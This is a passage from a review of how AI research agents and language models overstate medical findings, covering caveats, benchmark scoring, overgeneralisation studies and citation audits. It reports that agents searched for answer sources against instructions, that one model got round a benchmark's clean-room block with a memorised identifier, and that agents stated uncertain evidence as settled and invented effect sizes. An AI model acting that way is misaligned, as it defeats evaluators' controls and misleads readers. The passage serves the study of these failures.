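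In the trial by Adams and colleagues, a discouraging 80% of news items lacked a causality statement even though the press release had one. The trial did not measure what readers concluded from the news, so it is evidence only about how findings are retold. A research agent also retells other people's findings, often after several rounds of summarising.

### Hard cases

"The drug improves survival" leaves out the population, comparison and period. A reader can take it as a summary of one trial's average result, which may be well supported, or as a forecast for any patient, which rarely is. Suppose a drug raises one-year survival from 50% to 55% among people with one type of lung cancer. If it harms nobody, 5 in 100 of these patients are alive at one year who would otherwise have died, and the trial provides no evidence about other cancers. A patient who reads only the generic sentence may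 expect a much greater benefit than the trial supports.

A grader could record a generic sentence about patients as a wrong claim about scope or as a missing caveat about the patients studied. The correction is the same, but the choice affects any count of errors, and it alone could lead two studies of the same model to report different rates. The surrounding text can settle most cases. If the previous sentence names the patients and the follow-up, the generic sentence is acceptable shorthand. If nothing nearby limits it, the grader should read it as a claim about patients in general and mark it unsupported.

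Some writers include the caveat but put it far from the claim. In *UK science press officers, professional vision and the generation of expectations*, the press officers interviewed cared that a caveat was present but not necessarily where it appeared, whereas journalists have repeatedly remarked that the public is unlikely to read a whole article. Some researchers, too, read only the abstract. The test should therefore apply to the part that the intended reader will read. If an agent puts "X reduces mortality" in its summary and the interval on page 14, the caveat is missing for everyone who stops at the summary. None of the reader experiments above moved a caveat while keeping its wording fixed, so they don't measure how much distance weakens it.

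A boilerplate caveat is present but carries little information. "Further research is needed" applies as well to a flawless trial with 40,000 patients as it does to the trial of X. If a caveat would fit equally well in a report on another study, it doesn't identify what is weak about this one. Nieman Reports' *Why Every Science Story Needs The Right Kind of Caveats* argues that stock journalistic phrases such as "a single study showed" can even project too much certainty.

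The experiment by Bott and colleagues suggests that a general caveat still changes the tone readers perceive. But adding one everywhere would lower confidence in strong findings as well as weak ones, which would over-hedge the strong ones. A hedge also doesn't cancel an over-claim in the same passage. *Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies* rates spin as low when the conclusion both expresses uncertainty and recommends further trials, moderate when it does only one of these, and high when it does neither. "X saves lives, although larger trials are needed" recommends further trials but expresses no uncertainty about the benefit, so it would still count as moderate spin.

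An agent may also work from a paper that states no limitations. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (Al Azher, Guo and Alhoori, 2026) cites a finding that 27% of biomedical papers contain no discussion of limitations. It adds that authors who do include one sometimes admit minor faults to avoid drawing attention to major ones, because they fear rejection. An agent that omits a caveat misleads the reader just as much when the paper omitted it too, and the caveat can usually be recovered from the results, such as the number of deaths, the length of follow-up or the patients enrolled. GRADE's reasons for lowering certainty can serve as a checklist of where to look.

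A paper's limitations section can leave out a lot. In a dataset that Al Azher and colleagues built from 2,700 machine-learning papers, the papers stated six or seven limitations each on average, and the published peer reviews added another 10 to 12. Many of the reviewers' additions would fail the test, since reviewers raise small points as well as large ones, and the numbers may differ for medical papers. Even so, a grader who compares an agent's summary only with the paper's limitations section would miss caveats that the authors left out. According to the same paper, a language model asked to supply the missing limitations without further guidance tends to produce boilerplate about biased data or poor generalisation.

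### Precision and recall in SciConBench

Jung and colleagues measure this distinction automatically in SciConBench, their benchmark of questions from Cochrane reviews. Software splits the agent's conclusion and the reviewers' conclusion into atomic facts, each containing one piece of information and rewritten to make sense alone. A language model then labels each of the agent's facts as supported, contradicted or not supported by the review, and checks which of the reviewers' facts the agent covered.

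Factual precision = (supported facts / all the agent's facts) × (1 − contradicted facts / all the agent's facts)

Factual recall = reviewers' facts that the agent covered / all the reviewers' facts

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an agent's conclusion contains 10 facts, of which 5 are supported, 2 contradicted and 3 unsupported. Its precision is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. If it covers 3 of the reviewers' 8 facts, its recall is 3/8 = 0.375. F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high, is 0.39.

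Wrong claims reduce precision, and contradicted ones do so twice, because they lower the supported share and trigger the penalty. If one of the 5 supported facts became unsupported, precision would fall from 0.40 to 0.32, or to 0.28 if it became contradicted. An unsupported claim, which may well be true, therefore lowers precision two thirds as much as one that the review shows to be false.

A missing caveat reduces recall if the reviewers stated it in their conclusion. If the agent above added one such caveat, recall would rise to 4/8 = 0.50, precision to 0.45 and F1 to 0.47. Every reference fact has the same weight, so a warning that the evidence on deaths is very uncertain counts no more than a background detail.

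The scheme can also penalise an agent for being careful. If the agent adds a true caveat that is not in the review, such as a safety problem discovered later, the judge has to label it unsupported. Precision drops from 0.40 to 0.37, recall stays the same, and F1 falls from 0.39 to 0.37. An agent tuned to this score would learn to include only the caveats that Cochrane's authors favour.

Splitting a text into facts further blurs the distinction between a missing caveat and a wrong claim when the caveat is a single word. If the reviewers wrote that X may reduce deaths and the agent writes that X reduces deaths, the judge can mark the agent's fact as unsupported and the reviewers' fact as not covered. The missing "may" then lowers both the agent's precision and its recall.

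F1 alone does not show whether an agent makes wrong claims or leaves out necessary ones. A conclusion with a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.40 scores 0.53, and so does one with the two figures reversed. Most of the first agent's statements are sound, but it omits most of what the reviewers thought necessary, while the second includes most of that content but many of its statements are wrong. Assessing over-claiming therefore requires looking at precision and recall separately, and even then recall counts omitted caveats and omitted findings together.

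### Weighted criteria in OpenBioRQ

The questions in Jeong's OpenBioRQ have no settled answer to compare with, so a language model drafts a checklist of five to eight criteria for each question and the benchmark keeps it fixed. There are four types:

- *must_mention*: a key fact, mechanism or method that belongs in the answer.
- *must_acknowledge*: an uncertainty or gap that the answer has to admit.
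- *must_ground*: a claim that needs real cited evidence.
- *must_avoid*: something the answer must not do, such as present an open question as settled or invent a citation.

Every checklist must include at least one *must_acknowledge* criterion, which checks for a missing caveat, and at least one *must_avoid* criterion, which checks for a prohibited claim or behaviour. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3, and a judge gives it a verdict of 1 (met), 0.5 (partly met) or 0 (not met). A 1 on a *must_avoid* criterion means that the answer avoided the fault. The answer's score is the weighted average of the verdicts, and it passes at 0.5 or above.

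One question is whether treatments that target the glymphatic system, a pathway that clears waste from the brain, could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. A shortened checklist with invented weights might give 1 point for mentioning a mechanism, 3 for acknowledging that no such treatment has entered a trial for Alzheimer's, 2 for citing real evidence, and 3 for not claiming that the treatments are proven. With these weights, an answer whose only fault is the missing caveat about trials scores 6/9 = 0.67 and passes. If it also makes the wrong claim that the treatments are proven, it scores 3/9 = 0.33 and fails.

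The actual checklist for this question is more lenient and has seven criteria. The table shows scores for two hypothetical answers that do everything else right.

| Criterion | Weight | Omits both caveats | Also claims proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention better sleep or sleep drugs that block orexin receptors | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Mention the position of the water channel AQP4 as a target | 2 | 2 | 2 |
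| Acknowledge that no treatment aimed at this system has entered trials for Alzheimer's | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Acknowledge that faster clearance may not be enough to alter the disease | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Cite real preclinical evidence | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Avoid claiming that the treatments are proven in humans | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Avoid inventing trial results or citations | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Score | 18 | 12/18 = 0.67 | 9/18 = 0.50 |

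An answer could therefore omit both caveats, tell readers that the treatments are proven, and still pass, because its score of 0.50 would exactly meet the cut-off. It would fail only if it made a further mistake, such as inventing a trial to support the claim. Jeong calls the cut-off a reporting convention and ranks the models by their average scores. But a developer who takes "solved" to mean "safe to show a researcher" would be misled about this answer.

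Unlike SciConBench, the checklist does not penalize a true caveat that it doesn't include, though it gives no credit for one either. Because points are added together, however, credit for naming a water channel can offset a false claim of proof. A benchmark could prevent this by failing any answer that breaks a heavily weighted *must_avoid* criterion, whatever its total, and by separately publishing the share of *must_acknowledge* criteria that each model meets.

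## How often do models overstate published studies?

Researchers use checklists like Jeong's to grade one answer at a time. To find out how often models over-claim, they need many summaries and a standard to compare each one with. The simplest standard is the paper being summarised.

### Summaries of single studies

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, LLaMA and DeepSeek. Of these, 4,300 summarized 200 abstracts, half from medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from general science journals such as *Nature*. The other 600 summarized 100 full reports of clinical studies.

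Two coders labelled the conclusions of every original and every summary as restricted or generalised. A text counted as generalised if its account of the results contained at least one of these:

- a generic, which describes a whole category without a quantifier ("parental warmth is protective");
- the present tense, where the past tense would refer only to the people studied;
- a recommendation, such as that doctors should offer a therapy, where a descriptive claim would report only that patients benefited.

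A model overgeneralised if its summary stated a general conclusion where the original text had stated a restricted one. One abstract reported that weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients. The summary omits the weekly dosing, the placebo comparison and the 26-week period, and "safe" goes beyond the abstract's conclusion, which concerned only blood sugar and body mass index.

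The table shows the percentage of summaries with generalised conclusions for the 100 medical abstracts. Of the abstracts themselves, 20% were generalised.

| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
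| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

Models rarely erred in the other direction. Given the plain request, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of the 100 abstracts and narrowed 3.

Across the models, an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, interval 1.11 to 3.26), and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee tested only one wording, which mentioned neither scope nor tense, so the result doesn't show that a specific request to preserve a study's limits would fail.

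They also report that newer models tended to do worse, with ChatGPT-4.5 as an exception. On the medical abstracts, LLaMA's rate of generalised conclusions rose from 51% to 89% between versions. Different settings could explain part of the trend, because the team used some models through a programming interface and others through public websites that hide the temperature, which controls how random the output is. At a temperature of 0, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. Companies have since replaced all ten models, so these percentages describe models up to early 2025 and can't be applied to current ones.

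Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarising research because none of its versions differed significantly from the original abstracts. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised the share of generalised medical conclusions from 20% to 40%, and its p-value across the full comparison was 0.064. This non-significant result doesn't show that Claude avoids overgeneralising, just as the small trial of drug X doesn't show that X has no effect on mortality.

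For the full clinical reports, Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries with short ones that experts write for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the original articles in how often they generalised. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek had 4.85 times the odds of generalising compared with the experts' summaries (interval 3.06 to 7.70). Press officers and journalists might have done worse than these experts.

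The paper describes that odds ratio as "nearly five times more likely", which overstates the difference. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and when the outcome is common, a ratio of odds is much larger than a ratio of chances. LLaMA 3.3, for example, raised the share of generalised conclusions from 20% to 89%, a factor of about 4.5, but raised the odds from 0.25 to 8.1, a factor of about 32.

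More seriously, the coders judged how broad the wording was, not whether the evidence supported it. GRADE's recommended sentence for high-certainty evidence, "X reduces the risk", is in the present tense, as is "X may reduce the risk". The coders would therefore count a model as overgeneralising if it rewrote a strong past-tense result in the recommended form. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that some generalisations are warranted and that many of the models' broader claims contained hedges such as "may" and "suggests". They count such claims anyway, because a user who asks for a summary hasn't asked the model to extend the findings.

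Peters and Chin-Yee's examples therefore vary widely in seriousness. One abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with fewer cancers among adults with obesity. DeepSeek changed this to "is associated" but kept the population and the comparison, which would mislead few doctors. Another abstract reported that, among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated" with a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". Peters and Chin-Yee list this as a change of tense, but it is also a clear over-claim because the model turned an association into a cause.

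Comparison with the original text also misses any spin that a model copies from an abstract. To detect this spin, a grader needs a standard from outside the paper, such as an independent assessment of the study in a systematic review.

### Scores on SciConBench

SciConBench checks models' statements against Cochrane's conclusions. In its September 2026 release, Jung and colleagues tested seven recent models on 185 reviews. The highest factual F1 was 0.411 out of 1, from gpt-6.1-sol, with a precision of 0.440 and a recall of 0.450. The other six models had F1 scores between 0.299 and 0.324. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest recall (0.481) and the lowest precision (0.264), so it covered more of what the reviewers had written, but a larger share of its own statements failed the check.

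The benchmark held 9,214 questions by October 2026. A language model turns the stated objectives of each Cochrane review into a question. The agent can search Google, open web pages and search open-access papers, and it must write a one-paragraph conclusion.

An agent with free access to the web can look up the answer. Jung describes agents that searched for the Cochrane review despite instructions not to. The clean-room rule therefore blocks the review itself, material published after it, and any search result with "Cochrane" in its title. The team has to keep repairing the rule. DeepSeek V4 Pro bypassed it by using a memorised identifier to request a review from a literature database.

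A model's training data may also include the review. For the benchmark's first test, Jung and colleagues chose 268 reviews published after January 2025, the latest training cutoff among the models. The 185 reviews in the newer test date from July 2025 to September 2026, and the training data of some of the seven models may include the older ones. Because the two sets of reviews differ, the rise in the best score from 0.337 to 0.411 suggests progress but doesn't measure it precisely.

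The table gives the first test's results. "Open web" means the agent had the same tools without the clean-room rule. The last two columns refer to the clean room. "Deep research" agents are commercial or open systems built for long searches.

| System | F1, open web | F1, clean room | Conclusions with a contradicted fact | Individual facts contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | 0.508 | 0.337 | 73.1% | 6.3% |
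| o4-mini-deep-research | 0.427 | 0.315 | 75.4% | 6.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.344 | 0.300 | 80.6% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.382 | 0.297 | 73.9% | 4.5% |
| Sonar Deep Research (100 reviews) | 0.351 | 0.237 | 62.0% | 3.9% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 0.392 | 0.220 | 70.9% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.213 | 0.194 | 61.2% | 6.3% |
| DR Tulu | 0.175 | 0.145 | 44.8% | 5.3% |

Every system scored 0.020 to 0.172 lower in the clean room. Jung and colleagues conclude that much of the open-web performance came from finding the reviewers' answer instead of working it out. Some of the drop could also come from losing useful evidence, because the agents' browser withholds any page containing the word "Cochrane", and independent meta-analyses often mention Cochrane's databases or methods. But the browser withheld at most 7.3% of the pages any system requested, so this is unlikely to explain the largest drops.

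Across all systems and settings, including models without tools, between 44.8% and 84.0% of conclusions contained at least one fact that contradicted the review. This share depends heavily on how many facts each conclusion contains. In the clean room, GPT-5.1's conclusions averaged 53 facts and DR Tulu's averaged 16. GPT-5.1 contradicted the review slightly less often per fact, but far more of its conclusions contained a contradiction because they included more facts.

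The figure is also sensitive to mistakes by the judge. Suppose each conclusion stated 53 facts and none contradicted the review, but the judge wrongly marked a random 2% of facts as contradictions. About two thirds of the conclusions would then appear to contain one. The share of individual facts marked as contradictions is a steadier measure, but a doctor reads the whole paragraph, and a single reversed finding may be enough to mislead them.

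### The tools that doctors and patients use

Jung and colleagues asked three products the same 268 questions without applying the clean-room rule, so all three could access the Cochrane review.

| Product | Precision | Recall | F1 | Conclusions with a contradicted fact | Individual facts contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 0.580 | 0.541 | 0.522 | 50.8% | 3.0% |
| Google AI Overview | 0.508 | 0.367 | 0.384 | 56.3% | 5.5% |
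| Google AI Mode | 0.443 | 0.380 | 0.361 | 59.0% | 6.2% |

OpenEvidence, a product for doctors, did best on every measure, slightly better than o3-deep-research on the open web. It still left out almost half of the reviewers' facts, and half of its conclusions contradicted the review on at least one point.

The audit's questions told each product to use the best and most recent evidence and to discuss strengths, limitations, uncertainty and contradictions. The products omitted or misstated findings despite this instruction, which most users would not think to write. An ordinary question might produce a shorter answer with fewer caveats, but the audit did not test this.

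### Low agreement and over-claiming

A low F1 score has several causes, and only some of them are over-claims, so an F1 of 0.411 does not mean that a model overstates 59% of findings.

In the clean room, o3-deep-research wrote about 30 facts per question, while the reviewers' conclusions contain 10 or 11 on average. Some of the extra facts are probably correct details that the reviewers had no reason to include. The review did not support 48.7% of the agent's facts and contradicted 6.3%. Over-claims could be in either group, but the first also includes an unknown number of true statements that other evidence supports well.

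Low recall is even weaker evidence of overstatement, because many omissions, such as a missing finding about quality of life, make a conclusion incomplete but not overstated.

The scoring method itself does not keep the agents' scores low. When Jung and colleagues submitted the reviewers' own conclusions as if an agent had written them, the conclusions scored 0.95. But this test shows only that the software can detect matching text. A second team of experts reviewing the same question from scratch would choose different details and perhaps different studies, and nobody has measured how they would score.

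Cochrane's reviewers can also be wrong. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Bobrovitz, 2025) reports that an automated system called otto-SR repeated and updated 12 Cochrane reviews in two days. It found a median of two eligible studies per review that the original reviewers had probably missed. In the new meta-analyses, two reviews gained statistically significant results and one lost significance. An agent that found the same studies could lose marks on SciConBench for reaching a better-informed conclusion.

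*Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (2026), a survey of published evaluations, found that favourable reports rarely came with verifiable safeguards, so such claims need independent checking.

### Errors in the conclusions

Reading what the agents wrote gives better evidence of over-claiming. Jung and colleagues examined 30 conclusions by hand and found common faults in the direction of the effect, the certainty of the evidence and the level of detail.

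In one example of misstated certainty, Gemini 3 Pro called the DASH diet, which is rich in fruit, vegetables and low-fat dairy products, a "powerful intervention". It wrote that "high-quality evidence" showed the diet reduced both cardiovascular risk factors and cardiovascular disease more than usual diets did. The Cochrane reviewers had found the effect on heart attacks, strokes and deaths inconclusive, and rated the certainty of the evidence low to very low. On the GRADE scale, the model overstated that certainty by at least two levels. It also put risk factors, which are surrogates for the disease, in the same sentence as the disease, so a reader could mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other.

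In another example, Sonar Reasoning Pro reported that behaviour-change programmes for children under ten with obesity led to "modest but clinically meaningful reductions" in body mass index and consistent improvements in activity, diet and knowledge. Jung and colleagues compare this with a passage from the review, which says only that such programmes "may slightly improve" quality of life. They classify the fault as a lack of specificity, but "consistently improve" is also a stronger claim than "may slightly improve".

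Agents both overstated and understated the certainty of evidence. Some over-hedged, describing high- or moderate-certainty evidence as low or very low. The analysis doesn't report how many erred in each direction.

The two texts can also seem to contradict each other because they address different questions. For bleeding in the brain, o3-deep-research wrote that large trials had found no statistically significant improvement in survival or recovery with early open surgery. The reviewers concluded that surgery to remove the clot may improve recovery and reduce deaths. Jung and colleagues present this as a reversed effect. But the agent was writing about one type of operation, and the reviewers about surgery to remove the clot in general, so both statements could be true. The agent may have erred by answering too narrow a question.

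Jung and colleagues also read the complete logs of 20 randomly chosen runs to find the agent's mistakes. In 18, the agent made synthesis mistakes, meaning it drew the wrong conclusion from what it had read. In 6, it made mistakes in finding or choosing sources, such as preferring older studies to newer and better ones. At least 4 runs therefore had both kinds of mistake.

Two of the synthesis faults are clearly over-claims. Agents turned "insufficient" or "very uncertain" evidence into claims that a treatment works, in some cases after retrieving the Cochrane review that contained those words. They also reported precise effect sizes that appeared in none of the sources they had retrieved. Twenty logs are too few to estimate a reliable rate, and Jung and colleagues don't report how many contained each fault. But the logs rule out the most charitable explanation for these cases, that the agent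 found different evidence from the reviewers and described it accurately.

### Conclusions from the same studies

In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026) gave models the same studies that the reviewers had used. Their benchmark, MedEvidence, contains 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews, based on 329 articles. The models received the full text of 114 articles and only the abstracts of the rest. The annotators kept a question only if studies with usable numbers made up at least 75% of the weight in the reviewers' analysis.

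Each question asks whether an outcome is higher with one treatment than with another. The model chooses from five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect and insufficient data. "Uncertain effect" means the reviewers analysed the data but couldn't reach a conclusion, and "insufficient data" means no study had enough data to analyse.

The best model in the 2025 preprint by Polzak and colleagues, DeepSeek V3, answered 62.4% of the questions correctly (interval 56% to 68%). Three clinicians from outside the project later answered 20 questions each from the same material and averaged 71.7%. Those 60 answers are too few to show that the clinicians were better than the model, but they do show that readers with medical training also disagree with Cochrane on more than a quarter of such questions when they spend about ten minutes on each rather than months.

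Every model did poorly on the questions whose correct answer was "uncertain effect", which models rarely chose and often confused with "no difference". One question was whether schoolchildren and staff who had been in contact with a Covid-19 case caught the virus more often if they took daily tests and stayed in school than if they isolated at home for ten days. None of the 24 models answered it correctly. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference", citing a rate ratio of 0.96 with an interval from 0.75 to 1.22. The reviewers had called the effect uncertain because the interval was wide and many staff test results were missing. DeepSeek V3 had also used the figure for infections with symptoms, although the question covered all infections.

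A second case concerned people with HIV and a fungal infection, who can develop a dangerous inflammatory reaction after starting HIV treatment. Reviewers had two studies of whether starting treatment early raises that risk. One found no significant difference, and the other found a significantly higher risk. A model concluded that the risk was higher. The reviewers called the effect uncertain because there were few reactions, the confidence intervals were wide, and the diagnosis depended partly on the judgement of people who knew which treatment each patient had received.

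Models can also adopt a study's framing, which is how spin would get from an abstract into a model's answer. One question was whether methylphenidate, a stimulant, reduces fatigue compared with placebo. The only study, in people with Parkinson's disease, reported that fatigue fell significantly in the drug group and not significantly in the placebo group. DeepSeek V3 concluded that the drug reduced fatigue. But a significant change in one group and a non-significant change in the other do not show that the groups differ, since the two changes may be almost the same size. The reviewers compared the groups directly and found no difference. Again, no model gave the reviewers' answer. One question can't show how often this happens. A proper test would vary a study's wording while keeping its results fixed, as the experiments on human readers did.

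Some errors understated the evidence instead. Three trials compared continuous chest compressions with compressions paused for rescue breaths, both given by untrained bystanders. None found a significant difference in survival, and a model answered "no difference". When the reviewers combined the trials, survival was better with continuous compressions (risk ratio 1.21, confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46). The model had counted non-significant results when it should have pooled the data, so it missed a benefit that the evidence suggests.

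Polzak and colleagues found that models' accuracy rose steadily with the certainty of the evidence, and they conclude that the models lack scepticism towards weak studies. The examples fit that explanation, but the answer format also contributes. "Uncertain effect" and "insufficient data" are mostly the correct answers where the evidence is weak, so any model that avoids them will do worse there. Prompting models to grade each study's design before answering did not remove the pattern, and it lowered DeepSeek V3's accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points.

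The five answers also do not capture the most common kind of difference in certainty. The annotators recorded both "X reduces deaths" and "X may reduce deaths" as "lower", so a model that drops the "may" gets full marks. They discarded questions where reviewers reported a difference but said they were very uncertain about it. MedEvidence can detect a model that finds an effect, or rules one out, where the reviewers reached no conclusion, but not one that states a tentative finding as settled. It probably misses much of the over-claiming that would appear in a written answer.

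### Models that matched experts

A team based mainly at the University of the Witwatersrand reported a much more favourable result in *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026). The team chose 24 papers on whether a virus resembling one that causes mammary tumours in mice also causes breast cancer in women. Three experts from a group of seven read each paper and answered questions about its reliability, the strength of its evidence and whether it met set criteria for causation. Four models from 2025 answered the same questions.

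The researchers then added each model to the panel as a fourth expert and checked whether agreement fell. Overall agreement fell with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash but did not change significantly with GPT-5 or GPT-5 Nano. Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently rated papers more favourably than the experts did, and both Gemini models tended to accept that a paper met a criterion for causation when the experts did not. A report based on those ratings would overstate the evidence that the virus causes disease.

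The lack of a significant change for GPT-5 doesn't prove that the model is equal to an expert, especially with only 24 papers. But the same test detected the Gemini models' leniency, so it would probably have detected a large difference for GPT-5 too.

The researchers also compared 75 written answers from each model with the experts' combined answers. GPT-5 left out 67 points that the experts had made, invented or distorted nothing, and added 62 points that the papers supported but the experts had missed. GPT-5 Nano left out 66 points and invented or distorted 7. Omissions were generally minor when the models explained a paper's relevance or extracted findings. In two of the most serious disagreements, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano under-claimed. They applied the definition of a criterion more strictly than the experts did, and concluded that a paper did not meet it when all three experts thought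 it had.

The results differ from SciConBench's partly because the tasks differ. In the Witwatersrand questionnaire, each model had one paper to read and answered direct questions about whether the paper had limitations and what they were. An agent that writes a conclusion from dozens of sources has to decide which limitations to look for and which to mention. A model could therefore identify limitations well when asked about them and still omit them from a conclusion it writes.

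Even when asked direct questions, the models were weakest on methodology. They failed to comment on the size or suitability of the sample, and they were less likely than the experts to point out errors or missing information. The experts' answers on methodology overlapped little, so an individual expert would have missed some of these points too. A small sample and a flawed method are two of the main reasons to lower a GRADE rating, so an agent that overlooks them has no reason to qualify a finding with "may".

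## Do the papers an agent cites support what it says?

A reader who doubts a sentence in an agent's report is more likely to click on the citation than to compare the sentence with a Cochrane review on the same question. The cited paper may not exist, or it may not support the sentence. Software can quickly check whether the paper exists by looking up its identifier, but a person or another language model has to read the paper to find out whether it supports the sentence.

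SourceCheckup (2025) was an early audit of whether the sources language models cite support their medical claims. Its developers wrote in Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* that there was very little evidence on whether the models could substantiate what they said. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, SourceCheckup found that answers with working links were not always fully supported, even when the model had retrieved its sources before writing.

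Other audits check only whether a reference exists. For MedResearchBench, Shi and colleagues had six AI systems write clinical epidemiology papers and reported that 2.9% to 36.8% of the references were hallucinated, depending on the system. A review on PREreview, a site where researchers comment on preprints, recalculates the lowest figure as 4.1% (2 faulty references out of 49) and criticizes the benchmark for looking up references only in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, or Crossref, a registry of publications. When Shi and colleagues added software that verified and repaired citations, the best system's citation score rose from 40.0 to 90.9. The system could have earned that score by replacing missing papers with irrelevant ones.

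### The OpenBioRQ audit

Jeong's OpenBioRQ, the benchmark with the weighted checklists, checks whether the papers an agent cites exist and whether they support what it says. Its main set has 12,553 unsolved questions from 12 fields. Just over half come from papers and trial registries, and the rest come from bodies that set research priorities, such as the James Lind Alliance and NICE in Britain. A language model extracts each question and rewrites it so that it makes sense on its own. For example, a remark that the cause of "PSVD" is unclear becomes a question about the mechanism of portosinusoidal vascular disorder, a liver disease.

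Jeong chose unsolved questions because a model can pass a test with a fixed answer by reproducing the expected source. Software searched for later papers and trial results to check that the questions were still open. It found no answers to the 657 hardest questions, but it could have missed answers that emerged through guidelines or gradual consensus.

Three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, answered questions using ten biomedical databases and tools. Of the 4,863 citations they produced, about 35 (0.7%) pointed to records that did not exist. An earlier check counted many times more citations as invented because the software recorded temporary refusals by the databases as missing records.

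GLM-5.1, one of the three models, then used the title and abstract of each real source to classify it as supporting the sentence, partly supporting it or not supporting it. Jeong calls the last group wrong-paper citations. Claude Opus 4.7, from a different developer, classified the citations again.

| Model | Identifiers that exist | Real citations judged by GLM-5.1 | Supports | Partly supports | Wrong paper | Wrong paper, judged by Opus 4.7 |
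|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 99.8% | 3,342 | 41.2% | 45.8% | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 99.6% | 1,210 | 29.8% | 49.9% | 20.2% | 13.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 84.7% | 97 | 4.1% | 39.2% | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| All | 99.3% | 4,649 | 37.4% | 46.7% | 15.9% | 10.6% |

The overall rate mostly reflects DeepSeek-V4, which produced 72% of the judged citations. Weighting each model equally raises GLM-5.1's estimate from 15.9% to about 30%, but that average depends heavily on only 97 citations from GLM-5.1 itself. GLM-5.1 was stricter than Opus 4.7 on the other two models' citations and more lenient on its own. It may have been biased toward its own citations, but 97 are too few to tell.

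These rates come from language models' judgements, and a human reader without medical training flagged fewer citations in a small sample. Reading only abstracts does not seem to have inflated the rates, since a check of 149 citations against the full text found a wrong-paper rate of 16.1%. If wrong-paper citations were spread at random, an answer with five citations would have a 58% chance of containing at least one.

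### Why almost every identifier exists

The 0.7% figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because a model can make up a PubMed identifier that still passes an existence check. PubMed numbers its tens of millions of records roughly in sequence, so almost any plausible number belongs to some paper.

*Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers* (Saqlain, 2026) shows that a cited paper can exist but be irrelevant to the claim. Two small Gemini models judged 100 claims from SciFact, a collection of biomedical claims that experts wrote and paired with abstracts. Working from memory, the models cited 335 PubMed identifiers, of which 327 existed. Another language model rated only 3 of the 327 papers as relevant to the claim. For a claim about immune signalling, one model cited a paper called "The proper eyeglasses for children".

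When the same models could search PubMed, 67% of their 399 citations were relevant, and they almost never cited a paper that the search had not returned. But a relevant paper may refute the claim it is cited for, so fewer than 67% of the citations may have supported their claims.

Invented trial numbers are easier to catch because ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry, uses only a small part of its possible range of numbers. That may be why most of the citations GLM-5.1 invented in Jeong's audit were trial numbers, which its output described as "based on training knowledge". Reliance on training knowledge could also explain some of the citations to the wrong paper, since DeepSeek-V4 answered 31.3% of the main audit questions without using any tool.

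GPT-4, an older model, shows the reverse pattern. *Evaluating GPT-4 Responses on Scars or Keloids for Patient Education* found that 383 of GPT-4's 3,250 references (11.8%) did not exist, but that 95.8% of the real ones supported the text. Roughly one citation in six failed in both this audit and Jeong's, but the questions and graders differed too much for the match to mean much. Checking whether the references existed would have caught about three quarters of GPT-4's failures but fewer than 5% of those in OpenBioRQ.

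### When a wrong citation hides an over-claim

A citation to the wrong paper is not in itself an over-claim. In Jeong's vaccine example, the 91% efficacy figure was roughly correct, and the only error was the identifier, which led to an eye study. Replacing the identifier would fix the citation without changing the sentence.

Jeong also tested whether wrong-paper citations were more common in answers that failed the checklist's criterion for citing real evidence. Across 879 answers, there was no clear association (risk ratio 1.07, interval 0.88 to 1.31). Of the answers that met the criterion but contained a wrong-paper citation, 73% also had a citation that supported its claim, though that claim may not have been the one with the wrong-paper citation.

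A wrong citation can hide an over-claim, because the reader cannot compare the sentence with its evidence. Suppose the model had written that the vaccine prevents 91% of infections for life. If it had cited the right trial, a reader could open the paper and see that the investigators had counted cases with symptoms over a limited period. If it had cited the eye study, the reader would learn only that the link was wrong, and might put it down to a clerical slip.

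When a citation points to the wrong paper, a grader should look for the right one before judging the sentence. If the right paper supports only a weaker claim, the sentence needs weaker wording as well as a new citation. If no suitable paper exists, the claim is unsupported. Jeong hypothesizes that readers may trust a working link to the wrong paper more than a dead link.

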